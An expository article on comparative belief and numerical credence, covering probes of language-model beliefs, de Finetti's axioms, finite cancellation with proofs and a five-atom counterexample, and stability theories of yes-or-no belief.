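# Comparative belief and numerical credence in language models

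## What comparative belief, credence and probing are

A comparative belief is the attitude of finding one claim at least as likely as another. A credence is a degree of belief in a single claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both notions come from the study of human uncertainty, and mathematicians have worked on the relation between them since the 1930s. More recently, researchers have applied them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some ask a model how sure it is of an answer. Others build a probe, a small separate model that uses numbers from inside the language model to estimate whether the language model represents a statement as true.

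It is an open question whether language models have beliefs. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that scientists who ascribe credences to these systems generally mean it literally, and that such credences plausibly exist, though the evidence is inconclusive. They also argue that even if models have credences, the experimental techniques in use may not track them, in which case most published attributions would be false.

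### Two ways to describe a belief

In *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, Titelbaum borrows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's distinction between classifying, comparing and quantifying. One can call a room warm, call it warmer than the room next door, or give its temperature. One can describe belief in the same three ways. Someone may believe that it will rain, be more confident of rain than of snow, or be 60% confident of rain.

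Suppose a power cut has exactly one of three causes, A, B or C. Someone finds A more likely than B, B more likely than C, and "B or C" more likely than A. She does not believe that the cause was A, that it was B, or that it was C, because she finds each less likely than its negation. A description in terms of yes-or-no belief includes only her lack of these beliefs and leaves out nearly all of her comparisons.

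Her comparisons form a comparative ordering, a relation that holds between two propositions when she finds the first at least as likely as the second. "Likelier" means that the relation holds in one direction only. Combining the causes with "or" gives eight propositions, if we include the impossible proposition that the power cut has no cause and the certain proposition "A, B or C". Her three judgments are enough to rank all eight if adding the same rival cause to both sides of a comparison never changes it. From least to most likely, they are the impossible proposition, C, B, A, "B or C", "A or C", "A or B" and the certain proposition.

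Some orderings are incomplete. Konek's *Comparative Probabilities* describes a game-show contestant who is more confident that a car is behind the first of three doors than the second, and behind the second than the third, but has no view on whether the first door is more likely than the other two combined. A full set of numerical credences leaves no such gaps, because any two numbers can be compared.

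A probability function assigns numbers to propositions in a way that meets three conditions. The certain proposition gets 1. No proposition gets less than the impossible one. When two propositions X and Y cannot both be true, "X or Y" gets the sum of their numbers. Credences of 0.40 in A, 0.35 in B and 0.25 in C meet these conditions if "B or C" gets 0.60 and the other combinations also get their sums. These credences fit the person's ordering, as do credences of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25.

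Numerical credences give the size of the gaps between levels of confidence, which an ordering does not. In Titelbaum's example, a job applicant must decide whether to turn down one offer in the hope of a better one. A friend tells him that he is the more likely of the two remaining candidates to get the better job. He will want to know how much more likely, because a 51–49 split might not justify the risk. But numbers can also be more precise than a person's confidence is. She may be more confident that a party will lose an election than that it will win, without being more confident by any exact amount.

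### Orders, scores and scales

Numbers can match an ordering without being probabilities. Squaring the credences above gives 0.16 for A, 0.1225 for B, 0.0625 for C and 0.36 for "B or C". The ranking of all eight propositions stays the same, but the squares for B and C add up to 0.185 rather than 0.36, so the third condition fails. Squaring is a monotone transformation here, meaning that it changes the numbers but keeps their order.

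As Hand (1996) recounts in *Statistics and Theory of Measurement*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales of measurement by which transformations of this kind turn one legitimate set of numbers into another, and argued that researchers should use only statistics that survive those transformations. On an ordinal scale, any monotone transformation is legitimate. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is ordinal because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*, it rests on which materials scratch which. Length has a ratio scale. Converting inches to centimetres multiplies every number by the same positive constant, so a plank that was twice as long as another stays twice as long.

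If credences are probabilities, their ratios are meaningful too. Writing 0.40 and 0.25 as 40% and 25% leaves A 1.6 times as likely as C, while squaring them keeps the order but makes the ratio 2.56. Someone who knows only the order of the causes has no reason to prefer either ratio, so getting the numbers in the right order is not enough to make them credences. Statistics computed from those numbers need the same caution. The median item stays the median under every monotone transformation, but the average can shift.

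### What a language model computes, and what a probe reads

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how a language model processes text. The model receives a text such as "New Orleans is in" and splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a chain of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the vector for "Orleans" includes information from the vector for "New". Then a small neural network transforms each vector separately. From the last token's vector in the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "banana" a low one. To write text, the system picks a likely token, appends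 it and runs again.

Those output probabilities concern words. A high probability for "Louisiana" after "New Orleans is in" is not by itself a credence that New Orleans is in Louisiana, since the model may also be predicting what someone joking, lying or mistaken would write next. Training does not by itself turn these probabilities into credences, because neither of its two phases aims at true belief as such. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the model to give the actual next token of existing passages a higher probability. In fine-tuning, people typically rate alternative answers, and further adjustment makes the well-rated kind more common. Critics such as Murray Shanahan have concluded that a bare language model knows nothing, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein think this confuses a system's goal with its means. Natural selection favoured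 reproduction, and humans came to track the truth on some matters as a by-product. A model might likewise track truth because doing so helps prediction. Their argument shows only that this is possible, and they do not claim more.

The vectors inside the layers are the model's activations, and they typically have thousands of entries. To build a simple probe, a researcher collects statements whose truth or falsity she already knows, runs each through the model and records the activations at one layer, often those for the final token. She then looks for weights that separate the true statements from the false ones. If h is the vector of activations, w the vector of weights and b a constant, the probe computes a score

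s = w · h + b

and classifies the statement as true when s is above zero. The weights pick out a truth direction: the further an activation lies along it, the higher the score. The probe never receives the text itself. Herrmann and Levinstein compare it to a device that would infer from a brain scan alone whether someone believes the claim she is considering. Similar methods have recovered grammatical features from language models and the state of the board from a model that plays Othello.

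Many probes then convert the score s into a number between 0 and 1, usually with the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−s)). This transformation is monotone increasing, so it ranks statements in the same order as s. The function puts any score into that range, so a reading of 0.8 does not by itself establish that the model has a credence of 0.8, or any numerical credence.

### Why not offer the model a bet?

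Researchers usually infer people's credences from their choices. Someone who chooses a dollar if A is true over a dollar if B is true presumably thinks A is more likely. Konek notes that for some theorists, including Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, being more confident in A than in B roughly consists in having this preference. The prices people would accept for bets give numerical credences as well as an order. Someone with a credence of exactly 0.40 in A would pay up to 40 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if A is true, and would sell the same bet for 40 cents or more.

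A second method pays people for their forecasts. Under the Brier score, someone who announces a credence of x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the proposition turns out true and 1 − x² dollars if it turns out false. If her real credence is p, she expects to receive

p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)[1 − x²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (x − p)².

Only the last term depends on what she announces, and her expected payment is highest when x equals p. If her credence in A is 0.40, she expects 76 cents if she announces 0.40, 75 cents if she announces 0.50 and 51 cents if she announces 0.90. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. Simpler rules can lack it. If the payment were x dollars when A is true and 1 − x dollars when A is false, she would do best to announce 0, even though her credence is 0.40.

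Herrmann and Levinstein argue that none of this applies to language models. Payment by the Brier score gives someone a reason to be honest only if they want the money. An experimenter can promise a model this payment, but the model cannot receive it, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. They also argue that models don't show enough other behaviour to reconstruct their preferences, because they have no bodies, do no long-term planning and only produce text. Models also share no evolutionary or cultural history with the people who would interpret them.

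The point about thin behaviour now looks weaker than the point about payment. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision, framed in up to three equivalent ways. Someone who maximises expected value would make the same choices whether told to act when the probability exceeds one third, to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to decide whether to take a bet that wins two points or loses one. Smolin and Wilder then inferred a single hidden number for each case from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly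 about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

So bets are informative about strong models even when no money changes hands. The weaker models partly support the older doubts, since they often required more confidence before acting when the prompt described the action as a bet. Their decisions still varied systematically with the hidden number, and Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief "not necessarily held directly in terms of probabilities". This is close to saying that the order was steadier than the numbers. Even for the strongest models, the probability scale comes from an assumption in the analysis, which ties the hidden number to the probabilities that the model states. Consistency across prompts also doesn't guarantee sincerity, because a model that gave the same slanted answer in every format would pass. The Brier score is designed to remove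 a person's motive for slanting their answers.

Konek mentions a view, held by Richard Jeffrey and James Joyce, on which the failure of betting would matter less than it seems. On this view, being more confident of one thing than another is a judgment that explains preferences but isn't made up of them. A person in a state of nirvana, indifferent between every prospect and the status quo, could still think A more likely than B. If a language model resembles anyone in this literature, it may be that person, and offering it bets would not reveal its judgment.

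### Four standards for a belief inside the model

With language models, unlike with people, researchers can read every activation and weight, change any of them and see how the output changes, and start each trial from the same state, so that the model has no memory of the last one. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose to look inside the model for a representation of truth, meaning an internal way of marking a sentence as true or false, or as more or less probable, that the model uses in producing its output. They set four standards for such a representation, each of which it can meet to different degrees.

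The first requirement is accuracy. Where we expect the model to be right, the beliefs a probe reads should mostly be true, or, if it reads degrees of belief, they should score well under a strictly proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. Otherwise the representation could not help explain why the model performs well. This requirement applies only where people know the answer and agree on it, which excludes much of economics and philosophy and nearly everything about the future. Even on settled questions, true claims tend to have other properties in common, such as being easy to verify online or believed by most Westerners, and a probe may have found one of those instead of truth.

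Coherence requires yes-or-no beliefs to be logically consistent, or nearly so, and degrees of belief to obey the probability axioms. Sentences that mean the same thing, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", should receive the same reading. A probe that works for individual sentences should also work for logical combinations of them, such as conjunctions. Testers can check all this without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, for example, but a model's credences that it is even and that it is odd should sum to 1. The weakness of these tests is that other properties, such as being true in a particular fictional world, are just as coherent as truth.

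Uniformity means that one decoding method should work for every subject. If truth lay in one direction for sentences about cities and in the opposite direction for sentences about numbers, a probe fitted to cities would give wrong readings for numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, which better techniques may make easier to meet. Meeting it would justify using a probe on questions whose answers nobody knows. Herrmann and Levinstein do not let any single standard decide, and early truth probes show why, since they did well on the kinds of sentence they were fitted to but badly on negated ones.

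The use requirement is that the representation shapes the output as a belief would. One test is to change the representation and see whether the output changes. For example, a model might recommend an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If it recommends a newspaper instead after its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" is pushed towards falsity, that is evidence that it was relying on the representation. The test is harder to apply to belief than to grammar because what a believer does also depends on its goals. An honest model and a deceptive one, for instance, would both benefit from true beliefs but would write different things.

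All four standards concern beliefs at a single time, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs should fit together over the course of a conversation. This has some practical importance, because a measurement of belief may reflect one run of a model more than the model itself. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason several times about the same case, about half of the variation in the probabilities stated afterwards was associated with which passage of reasoning preceded them.

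*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), an experimental study of how models choose between options, cites these standards to argue against attributing a belief on the basis of a single verbal report. But the standards offer little help in determining whether a model's beliefs are comparative, because the coherence standard covers yes-or-no belief and degrees of belief but nothing between the two. Herrmann and Levinstein mention comparative belief only once, in a footnote citing *Probing the Quantitative—Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023), by Ibeling, Icard and colleagues. That paper, a work of logic, studies formal languages for probability, from ones that express only comparisons to ones that include full arithmetic. It shows, among other results, that different probability functions can produce the same order. It also reports that people appear to make comparisons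 more reliably, and more stably over time, than they give point estimates, which is a reason to take comparisons seriously as data.

The gap affects how one grades a probe. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to the statement that A caused the power cut, 0.8 to the statement that B did and 0.7 to the statement that C did. These numbers fail as credences because the three causes exclude one another, so their probabilities cannot sum to 2.4. Yet if the same probe gives 0.92 to "B or C", 0.94 to "A or C" and 0.96 to "A or B", it ranks all six statements in the same order as the person in the example.

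## Proofs about when an ordering fits a probability function

The probe's ordering of the six statements is representable, meaning that some probability function ranks them in exactly that order. One such function has credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Some orderings that look sensible are not representable. Bruno de Finetti proposed a short list of axioms that he thought only representable orderings would satisfy. In 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg showed that some unrepresentable orderings satisfy them too, and found what had to be added to the list.

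### De Finetti's axioms

Suppose there are finitely many possibilities, of which exactly one is true. Call these atoms, and call any combination of atoms joined by "or" an event. With n atoms there are 2ⁿ events, including the impossible event ∅, which contains no atoms, and the certain event Ω, which contains them all. Write X ≽ Y when someone finds X at least as likely as Y, and X ≻ Y when she finds X likelier. As Konek states them, de Finetti's axioms are:

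1. Ω ≻ ∅.
2. X ≽ ∅ for every event X.
3. If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
4. For any two events, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
5. If Z has no atom in common with X or with Y, then X ≽ Y if and only if X ∪ Z ≽ Y ∪ Z.

Under the last axiom, quasi-additivity, a comparison never changes when the same event, incompatible with both sides, is added to each. Ibeling and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a condition with no third event: X ≽ Y exactly when the part of X outside Y is at least as likely as the part of Y outside X. Which event is more likely therefore doesn't depend on what the two share.

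Every representable ordering satisfies all five axioms. It satisfies quasi-additivity because p(X ∪ Z) = p(X) + p(Z) and p(Y ∪ Z) = p(Y) + p(Z), so p(Z) cancels when the two are compared. Konek's game-show contestant violates completeness and quasi-additivity, because she finds the first door likelier than the second but has no view on whether "first or third" is likelier than "second or third".

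De Finetti conjectured the converse, that any ordering of finitely many events that satisfies the axioms is representable. Snow (2005), in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement*, recounts how de Finetti came to this conjecture. In the 1930s de Finetti had derived numerical probabilities from comparisons by adding an unlimited supply of equally likely propositions. Others later suggested using imaginary coin tosses to supply these propositions, which would not have suited de Finetti because he doubted that objective chances made sense. In 1949, replying to his friend George Polya, who thought numbers should play little role in modelling belief, de Finetti dropped the extra propositions and conjectured that the axioms were enough on their own.

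### A sensible-looking ordering that no probabilities fit

Suppose the power cut has five possible causes, numbered 1 to 5, and write {1,3} for "the cause was 1 or 3". Someone makes four judgments, where ≺ means "is less likely than":

{4} ≺ {1,3}
{2,3} ≺ {1,4}
{1,5} ≺ {3,4}
{1,3,4} ≺ {2,5}

No event appears twice, so transitivity does not connect the judgments directly. The two events in each comparison share no cause, so quasi-additivity cannot simplify the comparison. One can find the problem only by counting how often each cause appears in the judgments.

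| Cause | Less likely events that contain it | Likelier events that contain it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1,5}, {1,3,4} | {1,3}, {1,4} |
| 2 | {2,3} | {2,5} |
| 3 | {2,3}, {1,3,4} | {1,3}, {3,4} |
| 4 | {4}, {1,3,4} | {1,4}, {3,4} |
| 5 | {1,5} | {2,5} |

If probabilities fitted all four judgments, the likelier events would have a greater total probability than the less likely ones. But both totals are 2p₁ + p₂ + 2p₃ + 2p₄ + p₅, so no probabilities fit. (Snow and Konek print the example with all four comparisons reversed. The argument is the same, since the counts still match.)

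To refute the conjecture, the four judgments must also belong to a complete ordering that satisfies de Finetti's axioms. Conder and Slinko (2004), in *A Counterexample to Fishburn’s Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*, give a general recipe for building such orderings: start from a real probability function under which the troublesome comparisons are all ties, then break the ties in the forbidden way. Here probabilities of 1/24, 2/24, 5/24, 6/24 and 10/24 will do. In units of 1/24, {4} and {1,3} both come to 6, {2,3} and {1,4} to 7, {1,5} and {3,4} to 11, and {1,3,4} and {2,5} to 12. Only five other pairs of events tie, and each is one of these four pairs with the same causes added to both sides. For example, {2,4} and {1,2,3} tie at 8. Breaking every tie in line with the four judgments gives this ranking of all 32 events, from least to most likely, with the braces left out:

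∅, 1, 2, 12, 3, 4, 13, 23, 14, 24, 123, 124, 5, 15, 34, 134, 25, 125, 234, 1234, 35, 45, 135, 235, 145, 245, 1235, 1245, 345, 1345, 2345, 12345.

The ranking is complete and transitive because it is a single list. It satisfies quasi-additivity because related ties break the same way and all other comparisons follow the original probabilities. Five is the smallest number of atoms for which a ranking can meet these conditions and still fit no probability function. The original example has only three causes, so the person's ranking could not fail in this way.

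Snow shows what has gone wrong without adding anything up. Judging {1,3} likelier than {4} amounts to judging that cause 1 has a bigger lead over the impossible event than cause 4 has over cause 3. The other three judgments, read the same way, mean that 4's lead over 3 is bigger than 2's lead over 1, which is bigger than the lead of {3,4} over 5, which is bigger than 1's lead over the impossible event. Cause 1's lead over the impossible event would therefore have to be bigger than itself. De Finetti's axioms don't rule this out because they rank events but not leads.

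### Finite cancellation

The missing condition generalises the count in the table. Take two lists of events of the same length, X₁, …, Xₙ and Y₁, …, Yₙ, in which events may be repeated. Call the lists balanced if every atom belongs to as many events on one list as on the other. Whichever atom turns out to be the true one, balanced lists then contain equally many true events. Finite cancellation is the following requirement, for every n:

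If the lists are balanced and Xᵢ ≽ Yᵢ for every i below n, then Yₙ ≽ Xₙ.

So nobody who satisfies the condition can judge every X at least as likely as its partner and at least one X more likely. The person with five causes does this when the events they judge more likely form one list and the events they judge less likely form the other, so they violate the condition.

Two of de Finetti's axioms are special cases. The lists (X, Y ∪ Z) and (Y, X ∪ Z) are balanced when Z is incompatible with both X and Y, so someone with X ≽ Y must also have X ∪ Z ≽ Y ∪ Z. The lists (X, Y, Z) and (Y, Z, X) are always balanced, which gives transitivity.

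Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg proved that an ordering of finitely many events is representable if and only if it is complete, ranks Ω above ∅, ranks no event below ∅, and satisfies finite cancellation. In 1964 Dana Scott restated the theorem and proved it in a different way. Konek and others call the cancellation condition Scott's axiom.

Snow gives a reason, which Scott did not, for a reasonable person to care about counting atoms. Suppose someone picks one event from each of several pairs, aiming for as many true picks as possible. In the example, she picks {1,3}, {1,4}, {3,4} and {2,5}, thinking each better than the alternative. Two of her picks will be true if the cause is 1, 3 or 4, and one if it is 2 or 5, but the same holds for the events she turned down. If each true pick paid a dollar, she would not be certain to lose money, as people with incoherent credences can be in the usual betting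 arguments. She would only have seen an advantage where there cannot be one. Snow accepts that this is less embarrassing than a certain loss, and takes it to show only that the person's beliefs served her badly in this task, not that they break a law of rationality.

### Why cancellation is enough

Representable orderings satisfy finite cancellation because balanced lists have equal total probability. The converse, that every ordering satisfying finite cancellation is representable, is harder to prove, and the proof restates it as a problem about linear inequalities.

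Write each event as a row of zeros and ones that records which atoms it contains. With five atoms, {1,3} becomes (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) and {4} becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). If p is the list of the atoms' probabilities, the probability of an event is the product of p with the event's row. The judgment {1,3} ≻ {4} then becomes the inequality

p · (1, 0, 1, −1, 0) > 0,

which is another way of writing p₁ + p₃ − p₄ > 0. A judgment of "at least as likely" becomes an inequality with ≥. Representing the ordering means finding one p, with no negative entries, that satisfies all the inequalities together. This is the same kind of problem as fitting a linear probe, with p in place of the probe's weights and differences between events in place of activations.

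A theorem that Theodore Motzkin published in 1951 leaves only two possibilities. Either such a p exists, or one can derive a contradiction by multiplying the inequalities by non-negative numbers, including a positive number for at least one strict inequality, and adding them up so that everything on the left cancels. Such a set of multipliers is a certificate that no solution exists. In the five-cause example every multiplier is 1. Written out, the four inequalities are

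p₁ + p₃ − p₄ > 0
p₁ + p₄ − p₂ − p₃ > 0
p₃ + p₄ − p₁ − p₅ > 0
p₂ + p₅ − p₁ − p₃ − p₄ > 0

Adding them up cancels every term on the left and leaves 0 > 0.

Since the rows contain only 0, 1 and −1, the multipliers can always be whole numbers. A multiplier of 3 means writing the same comparison three times. The total on the left is zero exactly when each atom occurs equally often on both sides. A certificate is therefore a pair of balanced lists with at least one strict comparison, which is a failure of finite cancellation. If finite cancellation never fails, there is no certificate, so by Motzkin's theorem there is a solution. Scaling it so that the atoms' numbers sum to 1 gives the probabilities.

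A certificate can involve many comparisons. For orderings without ties, Conder and Slinko report that n + 1 different comparisons are always enough to expose a failure with n atoms, though some may need repeating. Peter Fishburn had proved that four are enough for five atoms and conjectured that n − 1 are enough in general. Conder and Slinko confirm this for six atoms but refute it for seven, with an ordering that passes every check on six or fewer different comparisons and fails one on seven. Passing every check on small sets of comparisons therefore doesn't guarantee that an ordering fits a probability function.

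### Testing a list of comparisons

The proof doubles as a recipe for a test. A linear program, a standard computation that finds the largest possible value of some quantity under linear constraints, can search for the probabilities:

1. Give each atom an unknown probability of at least 0, and require the probabilities to sum to 1.
2. Introduce one more unknown, the margin m. For each judgment X ≻ Y, including Ω ≻ ∅, require p(X) − p(Y) to be at least m. For each judgment X ≽ Y, require p(X) − p(Y) to be at least 0.
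3. Make m as large as possible. The list of judgments fits some probability function exactly when the largest m is above 0.

For the three judgments about the original power cut, the constraints are

p(A) − p(B) ≥ m, p(B) − p(C) ≥ m, p(B) + p(C) − p(A) ≥ m.

The largest possible margin is 1/9, with probabilities of 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9, so the ordering passes. The margin cannot be larger because adding four times the first inequality, twice the second and three times the third gives p(A) + p(B) + p(C) ≥ 9m, and the left side is 1. An urn of nine tickets, four marked A, three marked B and two marked C, would reproduce the ordering. The credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 also fit. The program selects the probabilities with the largest margin, but the ordering itself gives no reason to prefer them.

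If she also said that "B or C" was likelier than "A or C", p(B) − p(A) would have to be at least m. Her first judgment requires p(A) − p(B) to be at least m, so m could not exceed 0. In the five-cause example the largest margin is 0, and the probabilities 1/24, 2/24, 5/24, 6/24 and 10/24 attain it by turning the four judgments into ties. When a list fails, the program's multipliers also identify a set of judgments that conflict.

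Mierzewski (2025), in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, uses Motzkin's theorem to characterise which lists of comparative judgments fit a probability function, even when a list mixes strict and non-strict judgments and leaves many pairs of events uncompared. A list with at least one strict judgment fits no probability function exactly when one can select judgments from it, with repeats allowed and at least one of them strict, so that no atom occurs more often on the likelier side than on the other. The result also answers a question about incomplete orderings that Konek had left open.

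Passing the test means less when the list of judgments is incomplete. The game-show contestant passes because probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 respect both her judgments. But every probability function that respects them also makes "first or third" likelier than "second or third", and she has no view on that comparison. She therefore fails imprecise representability, a stricter standard that Konek describes. It requires that a set of probability functions represent the ordering and that the person accept every comparison on which they all agree.

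Collecting the judgments for a complete check is much harder than doing the computation. Ten atoms make 1,024 events and 1,024 × 1,023 / 2 = 523,776 pairs. A computer can solve a linear program with ten probabilities and half a million constraints without much trouble, but half a million questions are a burden for a person and expensive to put to a language model. A tester willing to assume transitivity rather than test it can have the events sorted instead. Merge sort, a common method, needs at most 9,217 comparisons for 1,024 events, and the linear program then needs only the 1,023 comparisons between neighbours in the ranking.

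The choice of propositions matters even more than their number. Any ranking of any number of logically unrelated propositions, such as "Paris is in France" and "gold is denser than lead", fits some probability function, because probability theory lets each of them have any probability. A ranking can fail the test only when the list includes combinations such as "B or C", or other propositions that constrain one another.

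### A coin in place of infinitely many axioms

Finite cancellation is an infinite list of axioms, one for each length n. Ibeling and colleagues prove that no finite list of axiom schemes can replace it under ordinary rules of inference. A finite list can constrain only a limited number of events at a time. Using Fishburn's results, they show that for any such limit, there is a larger ordering that no probability function fits, even though every part of it within the limit can be fitted by one.

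A single extra rule of inference does the job instead. John Burgess proposed the polarization rule in 2010, following an idea of Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg. Let H be a new proposition that occurs nowhere in an event X or in a conclusion φ, and write ≈ for "is exactly as likely as". The rule is:

From "if (X and H) ≈ (X and not H), then φ", infer φ.

H works like a fair coin that splits X into two equally likely halves. If a proof assumes such a coin but its conclusion doesn't involve the coin, the conclusion also holds without that assumption, because one can add a fair coin to any probability model without changing the existing comparisons.

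The coin helps because "or" can represent addition only when events exclude each other. "1 or 1" is just 1, so it can't represent the sum p₁ + p₁. The coin splits cause 1 into two separate, equally likely copies, "1 and heads" (1h) and "1 and tails" (1t), and does the same for the other causes. A comparison between two events also holds between their halves, whichever copy of each cause is used.

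With these copies, quasi-additivity and transitivity are enough to expose the five-cause ordering. The judgments {1,3} ≻ {4} and {1,4} ≻ {2,3} give

{1h, 3h} ≻ {4h} and {1t, 4t} ≻ {2h, 3t}.

No copy appears twice on the same side, so one can join the two comparisons into {1h, 1t, 3h, 4t} ≻ {2h, 3t, 4h}. One copy of 3 and one copy of 4 cancel, which leaves {1h, 1t} ≻ {2h}. Cause 1 is likelier than half of cause 2. In the same way, the judgments {3,4} ≻ {1,5} and {2,5} ≻ {1,3,4} give

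{3h, 4h} ≻ {1h, 5h} and {2h, 5t} ≻ {1t, 3t, 4t},

and joining and cancelling these leaves {2h} ≻ {1h, 1t}. Half of cause 2 is likelier than cause 1, which contradicts the previous result.

One coin is enough here, but longer arguments may need more copies, and k coins supply 2ᵏ of them. Ibeling and colleagues prove that every comparative statement that holds under all probability functions follows from quasi-additivity, polarization, and a few basic principles such as transitivity.

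Snow doubts that adding coins can achieve what de Finetti wanted. De Finetti knew that extra propositions might save his conjecture if it failed, but did not pursue the idea, probably because he wanted axioms about a person's own beliefs, without gambling equipment. The coin is harmless as a device for proofs, but it assumes a good deal when used to describe someone's mind, because a person with views about five causes may have none about "cause 2 and heads".

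### Yes-or-no belief

On the Lockean view, someone should believe a proposition exactly when her credence in it is above some threshold. If the threshold is one half, the ordering alone determines what she should believe, because a probability is above one half exactly when the proposition is likelier than its negation. The person with three possible causes should then believe that the cause was not A, that it was not B and that it was not C, although she is certain that it was one of them.

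This is a small version of the lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with a hundred tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99% chance of losing. A Lockean with a threshold of 95% believes of each ticket that it will lose, but also believes that one will win. Any threshold short of certainty leads to the same problem in a large enough lottery. Lockeans therefore have to give up the requirement that a person's beliefs be jointly consistent.

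Such beliefs can still fit a probability function, and Scott's axiom gives a way to show this. Suppose we know only which propositions someone believes. We treat each proposition she believes as at least as likely as its negation, and each one she does not believe as at most as likely as its negation. We then fill in the missing comparisons in any way that gives a complete ordering, with Ω above ∅ and nothing below ∅. If at least one such ordering satisfies Scott's axiom, some probability function fits her beliefs, meaning that she believes everything with a probability above one half and nothing with a probability below it. She does not need to have made any of these comparisons herself. The three beliefs about the power cut pass this test even though they are inconsistent.

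Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory keeps beliefs consistent by requiring more than a high probability. A proposition is stable if its probability stays above the threshold whatever one learns that is compatible with it. Under the rule that Mierzewski studies, a person believes the strongest stable proposition and everything that follows from it. In the lottery, "the winner is one of tickets 1 to 99" has a probability of 99%, but it is not stable, because its probability would fall to 50% if one learned that the winner is ticket 99 or ticket 100. No other proposition with a probability below 100% is stable either, so a person who follows the rule believes nothing about which tickets will lose.

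At a threshold of one half, stability depends only on comparisons. A proposition is stable when each of its atoms is more likely than all the atoms outside it combined. In the power-cut example, A and B are each more likely than C, so "A or B" is stable. A alone is not, since "B or C" is more likely. The person therefore believes that the cause was A or B, whichever probabilities we use to represent her ordering. At a threshold of two thirds, each atom must be more than twice as likely as all the atoms outside combined. Credences of 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16 meet that condition for "A or B", but credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 do not, although the ordering is the same.

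Mierzewski's main theorem uses comparisons derived from what a person would believe after learning each possible piece of evidence. If she would believe atom x on learning "x or Y", where Y is an event that does not contain x, then x counts as likelier than Y. Otherwise, Y counts as at least as likely as x. For a threshold of one half, Mierzewski proves that some probability function that gives every atom a positive probability accounts for all her beliefs through the stability rule if and only if these comparisons satisfy Scott's axiom and her beliefs meet four simpler conditions. One of the four is that she always believes the evidence she has learned. With ten atoms, there are 5,110 such comparisons between an atom and a non-empty event, compared with 523,776 pairs in the full ordering. A second theorem covers other rational thresholds.

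The stability rule also has odd consequences. With credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the person already believes "A or B". If she then learns for certain that "A or B" is true, her credence in A rises to about 0.53 and she comes to believe A, so she gains a new belief by learning something she already believed. Under the rule, she can also lack a belief that she would acquire whichever way a question was answered. Suppose someone draws a ball from an urn holding four red balls, three green and three blue. If she learned that the ball was green, she would believe that it was not blue. If she learned that it was not green, she would believe that it was red, and so again not blue. But before she learns either, no proposition short of certainty is stable, so she does not believe that the ball is not blue. Mierzewski leaves readers to decide how irrational this is. Kevin Kelly and Hanti Lin have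 shown that some problem of this kind is hard to avoid. Under plausible assumptions, a rule that adjusts beliefs as probabilities change cannot both allow this sort of reasoning by cases and preserve existing beliefs whenever new evidence is compatible with them.

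## Proofs about how precisely an ordering fixes the numbers

An ordering that satisfies finite cancellation fits at least one probability function, and usually infinitely many. In a small example from Ibeling and colleagues, one function gives A a probability of 2/3 and another gives it 3/5. Both rank the impossible proposition lowest, then not-A, then A, then the certain proposition, as does any function that gives A a probability between 1/2 and 1. But A is twice as likely as not-A under the first function and only one and a half times as likely under the second.

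### The range that an ordering leaves open

Comparisons among more propositions narrow the range. In the power-cut example, let a, b and c be the probabilities of the three causes. They sum to 1, and the person's ranking requires

a > b > c and b + c > a.

The limits for each cause follow in a few steps.

- **A:** a is the largest of three numbers that sum to 1, so it is above 1/3. Since b + c equals 1 − a, the last inequality becomes 1 − a > a, so a is below 1/2.
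- **B:** b is more than half of 1 − a, because b is larger than c. Since 1 − a is above 1/2, b is above 1/4. It is also below a, and so below 1/2.
- **C:** c is the smallest of the three, so it is below 1/3. It is above 0 because b + c > a > b.

These limits cannot be any tighter, since credences close to each of them fit the ranking: 0.34, 0.335 and 0.325; 0.499, 0.498 and 0.003; and 0.499, 0.251 and 0.250. For a longer list of judgments, the linear program that tests whether any probabilities fit can also find the ranges, by maximizing and then minimizing p(A) instead of maximizing the margin.

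The ranking limits some ratios as well. Because "B or C" is likelier than A, and B is likelier than C, A must be less than twice as likely as B. The ranking does not limit how many times likelier A can be than C. For example, with credences of 0.499 in A and 0.003 in C, the ratio is about 166.

An ordering without ties cannot single out one probability function if there are at least two atoms. The ordering amounts to a finite number of strict inequalities, and all of them stay true under a small enough change to the probabilities. An ordering with ties can single one out. Suppose there are three atoms, A, B and C. If someone finds A exactly as likely as "B or C", and B exactly as likely as C, her credences must be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. But ties may be the least dependable judgments. Ibeling and colleagues expect a claim that two things are equally likely to be less stable than a claim that one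 is more than twice as likely as another.

### Incomplete comparisons and sets of probability functions

All the functions that fit the power-cut ranking order every pair the same way, and any one of them represents the ranking. No single function can represent an incomplete set of comparisons, because a function ranks every pair.
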